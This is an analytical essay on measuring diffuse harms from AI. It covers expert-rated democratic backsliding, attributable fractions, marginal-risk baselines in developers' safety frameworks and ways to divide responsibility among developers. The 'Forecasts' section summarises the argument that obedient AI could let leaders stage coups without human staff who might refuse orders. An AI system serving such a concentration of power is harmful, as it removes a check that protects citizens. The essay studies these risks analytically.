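Researchers can test what voters know, but they have no similar test for a court. Experts on the country have to assess whether its judges still rule against the government and whether the government obeys those rulings. Most figures on institutional decline therefore come from expert opinion, and political scientists disagree about how far to trust them.

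### Four things an institution can lose

Institutional erosion is a lasting loss of capacity, independence, accountability or legitimacy. For a court, these mean roughly the following:

| Quality | Meaning for a court | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | It decides cases competently and on time | Backlog of cases, rulings overturned for errors |
| Independence | Judges can rule against powerful people without fear | Expert ratings, dismissals of judges |
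| Accountability | Judges must give reasons, and someone can remove a corrupt judge | Share of rulings published with reasons |
| Legitimacy | People accept its rulings even when they lose | Surveys of trust |

One measure of institutional health can rise while another falls. In June 2025, Mexico held its first general election of judges. Elections make judges answerable to voters, but *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reform politicized the courts. The report also found that press freedom and civil society in Argentina came under attack after Javier Milei became president, yet he remained popular and his coalition won the 2025 midterm elections. AI could have mixed effects too. For example, software that drafts rulings might clear a court's backlog but leave judges less able to explain their decisions.

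### From expert ratings to a score

The largest global dataset on democracy comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem's *Methodology* describes how it turns opinions into numbers:

1. About five experts on a country answer specific questions, such as how often the government censors the media. Most answers run from 0 to 4.
2. A statistical model estimates how strict and how reliable each expert is. It learns this partly from experts who rate several countries or rate the same invented cases.
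3. For each question, the model gives a best estimate and a range that has a 68% chance of containing the true value.
4. V-Dem combines the estimates into indices from 0 to 1, which have ranges of their own.

The last step involves deciding whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index has five parts: the right to vote, elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the index is the average of two figures, one found by adding the parts and the other by multiplying them. If nobody may vote, the product is zero, however free the press is. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index also covers courts, checks on the government and civil liberties.

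A small fall in a score may be noise. V-Dem treats a change as significant if the 68% ranges around the two scores do not overlap, and Nord and colleagues also require a change of at least 0.05 on an index. The overlap rule alone is fairly lenient. If the errors in the two estimates were independent and equally large, it would register a change in about one in six institutions that had not changed. The true rate is probably lower, because many of the same experts rate both years and some of their errors cancel out.

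A second rule identifies slow declines. Under the default settings in the *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020), an episode begins when a country loses at least 0.01 on the electoral index in a year, but it counts only if the total loss reaches 0.10. It ends if the country clearly recovers or goes about five years without another such loss. By a slightly updated version of this rule, 44 countries were in decline at the end of 2025.

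This suits diffuse harm well, because many small losses can add up to one large one. But the rule detects slow declines late. Cambodia's score fell gradually for a decade. Nord and colleagues could identify the episode only with the data for 2025, and they then dated its start to 2015.

### Are the experts too gloomy?

Expert ratings show a modest worldwide decline in democracy. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked for the same decline in facts that need little judgment, such as who won an election, and found little sign of it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

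1. Leaders who undermine democracy mostly want to stay in power.
2. If more of them were succeeding, ruling parties would lose fewer elections.
3. Ruling parties have lost about as often since 2000 as they did in the late 1990s.
4. So either experts have become harsher, or leaders are using subtler methods that such facts do not capture.
5. Harsher experts probably explain at least part of the difference.

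Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. Attempts to evade term limits show no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000, but murders of journalists have fallen since about 2008. Little and Meng accept that democracy has declined in some countries, including Hungary and Venezuela, but doubt that the world as a whole has seen a major decline.

Critics suspect that experts have become stricter in rating democracy, because news coverage of democratic decline has grown and could make the same behavior look worse than it used to. V-Dem's model can correct for differences in strictness between experts, but it would probably miss a change that made all of them stricter at once, as Knutsen and colleagues concede.

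They mainly reply that elections are the wrong measure of erosion. Elected leaders now tend to weaken the press, the courts and civil society, and may still lose the next election. Facts about formal rules can also mislead. Rafael Correa abolished term limits in Ecuador to seek a third term, while Recep Tayyip Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as part of centralizing power, so counting term limits would make Turkey look more democratic than Ecuador. Recording even simple facts requires some judgment. In one dataset of elections, two coders agreed in 83% of cases on average.

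Knutsen and colleagues also tested whether general pessimism among experts was lowering the ratings. If it were, scores should fall in nearly every country. But between 2012 and 2022, the electoral index fell significantly in 32 countries, rose significantly in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. Pessimistic experts might also lower their earlier ratings, but fewer than 1.4% of experts changed any earlier rating, and those who did were not systematically more pessimistic.

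These tests count against a uniform bias, but only indirectly, and a later experiment came closer to testing the cause. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide. The researchers asked half of them about the world first and the other half about their own country first. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more improvement, those asked about the world first rated their own country's trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, but the margin of error for the difference included zero. Asking about the world first did make experts gloomier about local restaurants, whose trend they rated at 0.63 instead of 0.71.

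The restaurant result suggests that a passing mood sways experts less on their own subject. However, one survey question is a much weaker influence than ten years of alarming news, and the margin of error for democracy also included a drop of 0.11. The experiment makes a large bias less likely but does not rule out a moderate one. Replacing the experts with AI would not solve the problem. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* concludes that models have attitudes whose direction and strength nobody knows in advance.

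In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng reasonably ask why, if leaders have weakened people's rights, they are not staying in power longer. Voters may be punishing them. Little and Meng also point out that the disagreement is partly about standards of evidence. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues built scores from observable facts and found a very small decline. Weitzel and colleagues regard this decline as evidence of backsliding, but Little and Meng object that it is well within the margin of error.

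Little and Meng's first premise is that leaders erode institutions in order to stay in power. This is the weakest part of their argument when applied to AI, which may cause erosion without any such leader. If judges gradually lose the ability to question software, ruling parties could go on losing elections at the usual rate, so electoral data would not show the damage. Expert ratings might, but only if researchers ask the experts about competence as well as political pressure.

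The measured size of a decline also depends on the index. Pew Research Center compiled three ratings of the United States. Between the 2024 and 2025 scores, Freedom House's fell from 84 to 81 out of 100, the Economist Intelligence Unit's from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10, and V-Dem's liberal democracy index from 0.75 to 0.57 out of 1. These drops equal 3%, 2% and 18% of their scales. An assessor who relied on only one index could call the same year a slight decline or a historic one. V-Dem calculates that only 36 of 25,464 yearly scores since 1789 followed a larger one-year drop.

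### Putting a price on democracy

An index score has no natural unit that an assessor could compare with deaths or lost jobs. Economists have come closest to providing one by estimating democracy's effect on income. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) found that countries that became democracies had about 20% higher income per person 25 years later than they would otherwise have had. The estimate adjusts for each country's earlier income because countries often democratize after an economic slump, and the recovery could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of democracy.

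Suppose the hypothetical country of 10 million people produces $40,000 per person, or $400 billion a year. If losing democracy undid the whole 20% gain, output would eventually fall to about $333 billion, a loss of $67 billion a year. The institutions case is much milder than a full collapse of democracy, but if weaker courts and election officials raised the chance of such a collapse by ten percentage points, the expected loss would be $6.7 billion a year. A two-point increase would mean an expected loss of $1.3 billion a year, more than the $1 billion of damage in California's definition of a catastrophe.

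Nobody knows the right number of points. Of the 44 countries that Nord and colleagues list as in decline, 28 were democracies at the start, and 15 of those have since become autocracies. The list leaves out countries whose decline has ended, such as South Korea, so these figures don't show that a declining democracy has a 54% chance of collapse.

The 20% figure is also in dispute. In *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth*, Ruiz Pozuelo, Slipowitz and Vuletin (2016) asked 165 experts why countries had democratized. After setting aside the cases that economic turmoil had helped to cause, they found no effect on growth. In *Matching Methods for Causal Inference with Time-Series Cross-Sectional Data*, Imai, Kim and Wang (2023) reanalyzed the data behind the 20% figure. They found little gain from becoming a democracy but a loss of income from ceasing to be one, which is the more relevant result for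 erosion.

Even an undisputed monetary estimate would leave out most of what people value in free institutions. If a government abolished fair trials and the economy grew as before, the monetary loss would be zero, but people would be imprisoned without a fair trial and everyone else would lose a protection against the same treatment.

Income is also a poor measure of a country's ability to correct its mistakes, because this ability matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a government adopts a policy that wastes $2 billion a year. The policy wastes $8 billion if a free press exposes it and voters remove the government after four years, but $24 billion if officials hide the evidence and it lasts 12 years. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar argument in *Development as Freedom* (1999), observing that no substantial famine had occurred in a functioning democracy. An average effect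 on growth gives little idea of such rare but very large losses.

### How AI could weaken institutions

Researchers have proposed several ways in which AI could cause erosion:

- Dependence: officials rely on AI advice that they can no longer check.
- Concentration of power: leaders use AI to replace staff who might refuse an improper order.
- Floods of submissions: AI makes comments, complaints and lawsuits almost free to write, so officials cannot read them all or tell which are sincere.
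- Weaker leverage: if governments and firms need fewer workers, strikes and taxpayers' demands lose force. This is part of a broader theory called gradual disempowerment.

#### Documented cases

Dependence on AI has already caused errors in court rulings. In October 2025, the American federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate told Senator Chuck Grassley that members of their staff had used AI to help draft rulings that contained serious mistakes. The courts' usual safeguards eventually worked, since both judges withdrew the rulings after lawyers pointed out the problems.

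*DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* (ProPublica, 2025) describes a case closer to concentration of power. A small team appointed by the Trump administration used a language model to pick out contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts and overstated the value of some, treating contracts worth as little as $35,000 as worth $34 million. AI allowed a few people to make a first selection that would otherwise have required many experienced officials. Staff were supposed to review the tool's choices, and it is unclear how many contracts the department canceled because of them.

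Public agencies have also begun to receive floods of submissions. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that Southern California's air quality agency had received more than 20,000 emails opposing limits on gas appliances, sent through a platform that advertises its use of AI. When the agency contacted some of the supposed senders, a few denied writing to it. The agency's board rejected the limits in 2025, though it might have done so without the emails.

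Officials may find AI-written messages hard to detect. In an experiment that began before ChatGPT existed, Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. The legislators answered the AI-written emails only about two percentage points less often than those written by people.

AI can also help agencies cope. In 2025, the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation, and the tool identified nearly the same themes as officials did. But using it would create a new problem if officials stopped reading the responses themselves.

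None of these cases shows a lasting loss of capacity or independence. The largest decline that V-Dem measured in 2025 was in the United States. Nord and colleagues attribute it to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency, including the dismissal of independent inspectors at 17 or more agencies, defiance of court orders and pressure on the media, none of which requires AI.

#### Forecasts

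The most serious claims about concentration of power concern the future. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and that sufficiently capable AI could remove this need. That need helped protect South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Legislators voted it down within hours, helped by soldiers and police who were reluctant to stop them. Obedient machines might have stopped the vote. The mechanism is plausible, but no government has yet replaced enough of its soldiers or officials with AI to test it.

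The forecast of weaker leverage is even more speculative. It would require much more job displacement than the recent employment studies have found. It would also take time to affect elections, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. An assessor could include both forecasts in a scenario, but should not count them as harm that has occurred.

### A fall from 0.80 to 0.65

In the institutions case, an index of the independence of courts and election officials falls from 0.80 to 0.65 in six years. If the index were a simple average of experts' answers on a 0-to-4 scale, the fall would be from 3.2 to 2.6 on that scale. V-Dem, for instance, asks experts how often a government obeys court rulings that it disagrees with, where 4 means "always", 3 "usually" and 2 "about half of the time". On this question, the country would go from slightly better than "usually" to between "usually" and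 "about half of the time", and a company that won a case against the government could no longer be confident of getting its money.

Real declines of similar size on V-Dem's liberal index give a rough idea of what else might happen, although that index covers more than courts and elections:

| Country | Starting point | Change by 2025 | Some of what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 2022 | −0.187 | The government closed the Special Prosecutor's Office and gained effective control of the judiciary and public broadcasters |
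| Greece | 2019 | −0.195 | The government weakened the rule of law and media freedom |
| Argentina | 2023 | −0.171 | Attacks on the press and civil society |

Nord and colleagues still class all three as democracies, so a fall of 0.15 would probably be a serious loss that voters could still reverse at an election. But the average may conceal a worse loss in one institution. If the index gives equal weight to courts and election officials, an average of 0.65 could mean that both fell to 0.65, or that the courts fell to 0.50 while election officials stayed at 0.80. The Dutch criterion for democracy would require experts to find out which had happened before classifying the case.

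The size of the fall is also uncertain. V-Dem's 68% range for the United States in 2025 was 0.51 to 0.62, or about 0.05 on either side of the best estimate. With similar ranges, the hypothetical country starts between 0.75 and 0.85 and ends between 0.60 and 0.70. The decline counts as significant because these ranges do not overlap. But if the errors are independent, the 95% range for the fall is 0.01 to 0.29, so the country has almost certainly declined, but the true loss could be negligible or nearly twice the estimate of 0.15.

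If the decline were 0.025 a year, the ranges would not stop overlapping until the fifth year. An official who waited for a significant result would do nothing for most of the period, but reacting to every fall of 0.025 would often mean reacting to noise.

A change in the panel of experts could distort the result further. Bright Line Watch's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* reports that experts who completed only one or two of its surveys on American democracy were the most pessimistic and the least accurate. If many new experts joined the panel in the hypothetical country, they might lower the score by, say, 0.03 even if the courts had not changed. An assessor could check for this by recalculating the score from only the experts who rated all six years.

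Records of particular events, such as judges dismissed, rulings ignored and election officials replaced, would also help. Democratic Erosion (2025), in a guide to these measures, notes that event data give more detail about what is happening on the ground but are hard to combine for comparisons between countries. For the institutions case, that detail matters more than a ranking. If the records included rulings that judges had copied from faulty software, they would also provide the first evidence that AI had played a part, which the index alone cannot provide.

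## How much of a harm to attribute to AI, or to one developer

Even a complete record of copied rulings and dismissed judges would not show how much of a country's decline was due to AI, or to one company's models. An assessor has three questions to answer:

1. Did the outcome get worse?
2. How much of the harm was due to AI?
3. How much of AI's part was due to one model or developer?

In the jobs case, 400,000 more people are out of work after eight years. If half of them would have been out of work anyway, AI accounts for 200,000. If one company's models do a tenth of the automated work, its share might be 20,000. The last figure is the least certain, partly because people disagree about what counts as a share of responsibility. California's law, for example, counts a harm only if a model contributes "materially" to it, but gives no figure for how much that is.

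Comparing conditions before and after AI can mislead even if the data are good. If voters' knowledge would have risen from 70% to 75% without AI but stayed at 70%, AI did harm even though their knowledge didn't fall. A decline is still a reason to investigate.

### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists answer the second question with the attributable fraction. *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes* defines it by comparing the real world with one in which nobody was exposed to the cause:

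Attributable fraction = (cases observed − cases without the exposure) ÷ cases observed

Nobody can observe the second world, so researchers estimate it from differences between people. The most popular formula dates from 1953 and is named after Levin, who proposed it. As *An Intuitive Approach to Understanding the Attributable Fraction of Disease* explains, it needs only two figures:

Attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1))

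- p is the share of the population exposed to the cause.
- RR, the relative risk, is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among everyone else.

If unexposed people have a risk of 1 unit, the average risk in the whole population is 1 + p(RR − 1). The excess due to exposure is p(RR − 1), and dividing it by the average risk gives the fraction.

In the knowledge case, 45% of the country's 8 million adults, or 3.6 million people, give wrong answers about an election after five years. If 40% of adults get news from chatbots and are 1.5 times as likely as other adults to answer wrongly, then p(RR − 1) is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the attributable fraction is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%. Chatbots would account for 600,000 of the 3.6 million people who answer wrongly.

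This is 17% of all wrong answers but half of the increase, because 2.4 million adults already answered wrongly at the start. Both figures are correct if nobody used chatbots for news at that point. An assessor who reports only one has to say which it is.

#### Confounding

The formula assumes that chatbots are the reason users answer wrongly more often. But users may differ from other adults in some way that also affects their answers, which is called confounding. The table shows how confounding could produce a relative risk of 1.5 even if chatbots did no harm at all:

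| | Chatbot users | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Number of adults | 3.2 million | 4.8 million |
| Share who ignore politics | 62.5% | 25% |
| Wrong answers among those who ignore politics | 75% | 75% |
| Wrong answers among those who follow politics | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong answers overall | 56.25% | 37.5% |

Among people with the same interest in politics, chatbot users do no worse than non-users. The formula still gives 17%, although the true figure is zero. Confounding can also hide harm. If chatbot users were unusually well educated, they might answer as well as other adults even though chatbots had made them worse informed. The employment studies have a similar problem because college graduates are concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI.

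Researchers can adjust the relative risk for known differences, but *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* warns that Levin's formula is guaranteed to be valid only when there is no confounding. The formula for an adjusted relative risk multiplies the share of cases who were exposed by (RR − 1) ÷ RR. Suppose the relative risk falls to 1.2 after adjustment. Half of the people who answered wrongly use chatbots, so the correct fraction is 0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 8.3%. Levin's formula would give 7.4%, an error of about 33,000 people, which is much smaller than the error from not adjusting. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) examines this bias and ways to correct it.

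#### Why fractions can exceed 100%

The attributable fractions of several causes need not add up to 100%, because one case can depend on more than one cause. Suppose that a country's courts issue 100 seriously mistaken rulings:

- 70 happened because software gave bad advice and an overworked judge did not check it.
- 20 happened because of the software alone.
- 10 happened because of overwork alone.

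Without the software, 90 of the 100 mistakes would not have occurred, and without the judges' overwork, 80 would not have. These fractions, 90% and 80%, add up to 170%, but both are correct because each describes the effect of removing one cause and leaving the other in place. A government therefore can't add the two figures together, and a software company can't reduce its own figure by pointing to the overworked judges.

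Attributable fractions can add up to less than the whole harm. If either of two chatbots would have been enough to mislead a voter who used both, the voter would still have been misled with one removed. Each chatbot then has an attributable fraction of zero, although together they caused the error.

#### When everyone is exposed

Levin's formula needs an unexposed group for comparison, and a diffuse harm may not leave one. People who never use chatbots may still read articles written with them or hear false claims from friends who use them. If these indirect effects raise the number of wrong answers among nonusers, the relative risk falls and the formula understates the harm. The institutions case is harder still, because everyone in the country depends on the same courts.

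Climate scientists have the same difficulty because they cannot observe an Earth without human emissions, so they simulate one. In *Human contribution to the European heatwave of 2003* (2004), Stott, Stone and Allen compared climate models with and without human influence and concluded that it had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a heatwave. If the risk exactly doubled, the attributable fraction is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. This is a fraction of the risk, so it doesn't mean that human activity caused half of the heatwave's deaths or that the heatwave would certainly not have occurred without it.

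No model of voters or judges is nearly as reliable as climate models, which rest on well-tested physics. Instead of simulating AI's effect on courts, researchers could compare courts that adopted the software early with similar courts that adopted it later. This would work better, provided that the early adopters weren't already having problems.

### Baselines in company frameworks

To attribute harm to a single model, a company has to decide what the world would be like without it. The model's marginal risk is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in that baseline world. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two possible baselines. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

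Several companies use both kinds of baseline:

| Company | Baseline for judging a model's abilities | How other companies' models can matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021 for biological and chemical threats, researchers' output in 2024 for AI self-improvement | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google | A world without generative AI, for misuse | Similar public models with few safeguards can make a release less risky in Google's assessment |
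| Anthropic | For new biological and chemical weapons, a world with, for example, only the best models of 2023 | Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by the risks that other companies' models pose anyway |

The OpenAI entries come from the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

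Google's baseline for deciding whether a model has reached the manipulation level is a world without generative AI. When it then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. Suppose Google's model would let propagandists mislead 100,000 voters they could not have misled without generative AI, but a rival's public model would let them mislead 97,000 of the same voters. Google's model would add 100,000 misled voters compared with a world without generative AI, but 3,000 compared with a world that has the rival's model.

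AI companies commonly assess a model's risk relative to competitors' models, a practice that is unusual in other industries. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks did so, explicitly or implicitly. The researchers find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

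The companies' reasoning makes some sense for attacks. If a terrorist can already get help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on a second model may not prevent much. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it concludes that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly and remains more protective than the rival.

But Williams and colleagues point out that some risks grow with the number of people exposed. For example, two chatbots that give bad health advice will reach more people than one. Structural risks may grow in the same way. Comparing a model with its rivals therefore works poorly for diffuse harm. A terrorist needs only one model, but a chatbot that misinforms 3 million users does extra harm even if another chatbot already misinforms 3 million different people.

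The comparison is fair only to the extent that users would otherwise have used a rival. If 2 million of the 3 million would have used an equally misleading chatbot anyway, the new one adds 1 million misinformed people. A company therefore needs to estimate how many of its users would have used a rival before it can call its marginal risk small, and none of the three frameworks explains how.

Anthropic is more open about the problem. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Another reason for the change, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic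 an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

Under the new policy, Anthropic must acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the company adds little to the total risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the risk report. These rules are useful safeguards against the company using competitors' risks to excuse its own, but they cover only catastrophic risks.

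Stating added risk as an absolute amount also helps because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, the same percentage rise means far more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks. They warn that if companies could include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline for added risk, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

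### How ten small contributions hide a large one

Suppose that AI accounts for 200,000 of the people out of work in the jobs case, and that ten developers each supply a tenth of the models that employers use. Each developer asks how many of these people would have jobs if it had never sold its models. If 95% of the automation would have gone ahead with a rival's model, the calculation for each developer is:

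1. Job losses involving its models: 200,000 ÷ 10 = 20,000
2. Losses that would have occurred anyway: 20,000 × 0.95 = 19,000
3. Marginal contribution: 20,000 − 19,000 = 1,000

A thousand jobs is 0.02% of a workforce of 5 million, so each developer could reasonably call its contribution negligible. The ten contributions add up to 10,000 jobs, and the other 190,000 lost jobs do not appear in any developer's total. Each developer's arithmetic is correct, but because each treats the other nine as part of the baseline, every assessment leaves out most of the harm.

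Small increases in harm can also add up across successive models. If each of 20 models causes 5% more harm than its predecessor, no single release looks alarming, but the last causes about 2.7 times as much harm as the model before the first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let overall risk grow exponentially. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises without anyone detecting it. A fixed pre-AI baseline would prevent both problems, although it becomes harder to estimate each year.

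The kind of harm also affects how far one developer's contribution can fall below the total. In an argument prompted by the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, one side reasoned that each leading developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total, since there are only three to ten such developers. The other side gave a counterexample with three developers, each assigned an independent probability of 80%. If that is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe that can happen only once, the total risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Removing one developer lowers it to 96%, so that developer's marginal risk is 3.2 percentage points, about 31 times lower than the total.

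Unlike a harm that happens only once, job losses can add up across developers. If customers would not switch to a competitor, each of the ten developers would add 20,000 job losses, a tenth of the total. Each contribution looks tiny because customers are assumed to switch, so a developer that relies on a small marginal figure should have to publish its evidence that they would.

Courts have dealt with harms in which every contributor can blame the others. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the same fatal cancer. Each mining company could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, because exposure at the other four mines was enough to cause the disease. By that reasoning, no company caused the cancer, but some courts would still hold every company liable for failing to protect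 the worker.

### Three ways to divide responsibility

#### Market share

The simplest approach divides the harm among companies according to their market share. The California Supreme Court allowed this in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about DES, a drug given to pregnant women that later harmed some of their daughters. Many companies had made the drug, and the daughters often couldn't find out whose version their mothers had taken.

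The American states' 1998 settlement with the tobacco industry also used market share. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, the four largest cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states an estimated $206 billion over 25 years, with annual payments that depend on each company's share of the market. The states did not have to show which brand had made which smoker ill. But the states and companies negotiated the sum, so it doesn't measure how much harm the companies caused.

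Tobacco was also an easier case in that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer many times over, so even substantial confounding could not explain the link. A relative risk of 1.5 from chatbots would be much easier to dispute.

Dividing harm by market share has two main weaknesses when applied to AI. First, it is unclear what to count. A developer could have a large share of users but a small share of revenue, and a model that anyone can download for free may have no revenue. Second, equal amounts of use need not do equal harm. A ton of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, but the harm from a chatbot conversation depends on its content, and one about a recipe does not affect an election. If a company had 30% of the market and its chatbot answered election questions correctly, this method would still assign it 30% of the damage to public knowledge, which would give it little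 reason to keep its answers accurate.

#### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, instead assigns responsibility by each participant's average contribution. An assessor imagines adding the participants one at a time, records how much harm each one adds, and averages the results over every possible order. In the asbestos example, adding the first mine causes no disease, adding the second causes the disease, and adding the other three changes nothing. Each mine comes second in a fifth of the possible orders, so each bears a fifth of the responsibility.

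The shares can also be unequal. Suppose developer A's models alone would displace 60,000 workers and developer B's alone 40,000, but both together displace 70,000 because many employers would use either one.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 60,000 | 10,000 | 70,000 |
| B first | 30,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Average | 45,000 | 25,000 | 70,000 |

If each developer counted only what it added to the other's effect, they would report 30,000 and 10,000 displaced workers and leave out another 30,000. Shapley values always add up to the whole harm, and a developer whose models do less damage gets a smaller share.

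Calculating the Shapley value for ten developers requires estimating the harm from each of 1,024 possible combinations of them, most of which have never existed. The result also depends on who counts as a participant. If the calculation includes the employers who dismiss workers, the developers' shares shrink, perhaps by half, since neither group could have automated the jobs without the other. A company could dispute the list of participants as easily as the harm estimates. The Shapley value is therefore more useful for showing why marginal figures are too low than for deciding how much a company should pay.

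#### An equal duty to monitor

A third approach assesses developers' combined harm instead of assigning each a share. Every developer above a certain size would have to measure how its models are used, compare the results with the same pre-AI baseline and report them to one public body. That body would add up the results and grade the total. If the total crossed a threshold, every developer would have to respond, however small its own contribution.

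One objection is that equal duties are unfair to small companies. A revenue threshold, like California's $500 million, would help. A more serious objection is that monitoring doesn't compensate anybody. It would count displaced workers' losses accurately, but they would receive nothing for those losses unless a government also taxed the developers or paid benefits.

Companies might also manipulate the figures. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from banking regulation, proposes standard tables for calculating risk, dual disclosure and a right for outside auditors to check the results. It argues that imperfect estimates are still valuable if companies have to document them, link them to specific controls and submit them to regular external review. Bank regulators use banks' own risk estimates, which are also imperfect.

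This third approach seems the most practical starting point for diffuse harm. It requires much less agreement about causation than the others, and it would produce data that a legislature could later use to divide the costs. Market share would probably be good enough for sharing the cost of monitoring, where rough fairness matters more than knowing exactly who did what.

### What developers know that outsiders do not

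Outsiders can measure employment, voters' knowledge and the independence of courts, but they can't see most of what people do with AI. Developers that run models on their own servers can. Among the possible safeguards against misuse, OpenAI lists monitoring users' requests, the models' replies and overall patterns of use. It also lists identity checks and human investigations. OpenAI describes these as ways to catch attackers, but similar records could help researchers to attribute diffuse harm:

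- Which tasks business customers give to a model, and whether people review the results
- How many users ask about elections, and how often the answers are wrong
- Whether the same people rely on a model more heavily from month to month
- When each customer gained access to a new model or feature

The last item could be the most valuable for separating AI's effect from other causes. If a company gives some customers a feature six months before others, researchers can compare the two groups' hiring during those months. The comparison is especially convincing if the company chooses the early customers at random. An outsider who knows only the date of the public announcement can't make this comparison.

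Developers also lack important data. They can see that an employer uses a model to process invoices, but not whether the employer has dismissed the clerks who used to do that work. They also know little about their rivals. Williams and colleagues note that a company may be unable to tell how capable a competitor's model is or what safeguards protect it, and that published test results may not be comparable. A post-AI baseline requires a developer to judge how much its own model adds to a risk, which is hard to do without this information.

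A statistics office could combine developers' records with payroll data and publish only totals, so that neither the developers nor the public would see what any one employer had done. But developers may have no record of how people use models they download and run on their own computers. Surveys of employers could supply some of this missing information, much as surveys of smokers told researchers who was exposed to tobacco.

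## Speed, accumulation and reversibility

Payroll records, surveys and developers' data on AI use produce new figures every month or year. An assessor using them to grade a slow harm has to choose whether to measure how bad things are now, how fast they are getting worse, or how much people have lost so far, and this choice can completely change the grade.

### Level, rate and total

In the jobs case, the level of harm is the number of extra people out of work at a given time, which reaches 400,000 after eight years. The rate of change is 50,000 people a year. The total harm is the work lost over the eight years, which is 1.8 million worker-years.

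The table compares this slow rise with two other courses that unemployment could take in the same country.

| Course | Largest rise in one year | Highest level | Total over eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rise: one point a year for eight years | 1 point | 8 points | 1.8 million worker-years |
| Spike: eight points for one year, then full recovery | 8 points | 8 points | 400,000 worker-years |
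| Small lasting rise: two points at once, for eight years | 2 points | 2 points | 800,000 worker-years |

If a framework treats a rise of more than five points in one year as severe, only the spike counts, although it causes the least lost work. If the framework applies the same limit to the level instead, the slow rise counts too, but not until the sixth year, by which time workers have lost 750,000 worker-years. The small lasting rise still doesn't count, although it causes twice as much lost work as the spike. If the framework sets a limit of 500,000 worker-years on the total work lost, only the two lasting rises count.

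Whether the total or the current level of a harm matters more depends on the harm. The total is probably the best guide to lost jobs, because every year out of work adds to the damage. For voters' knowledge of an election, the level on election day matters more, because voters misinformed two years earlier may have learned the facts by then. Both matter for courts, because unjust rulings add up from year to year and the current level of independence determines whether judges would stand up to the government in a crisis.

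The rate at which a harm grows mainly indicates how hard it is to adapt to. If 400,000 people lose their jobs in one year, they may overwhelm employment offices and retraining courses that could have coped with 50,000 a year. A fast rise is therefore a useful warning, but a harm that grows slowly can still be severe.

### A Dutch rule that missed slow rises

An earlier guide to the Dutch national risk assessment, *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* (Van der Horst, Pruyt and colleagues, 2012), graded unemployment by its rise within one year. It classed a rise of 2% to 3% (presumably percentage points) as "limited", 3% to 5% as "average" and more than 5% as "substantial". It put damage to the economy's vitality in class A, the lowest, if unemployment rose by less than 2%, real incomes grew and the government's deficit stayed below 4% of GDP.

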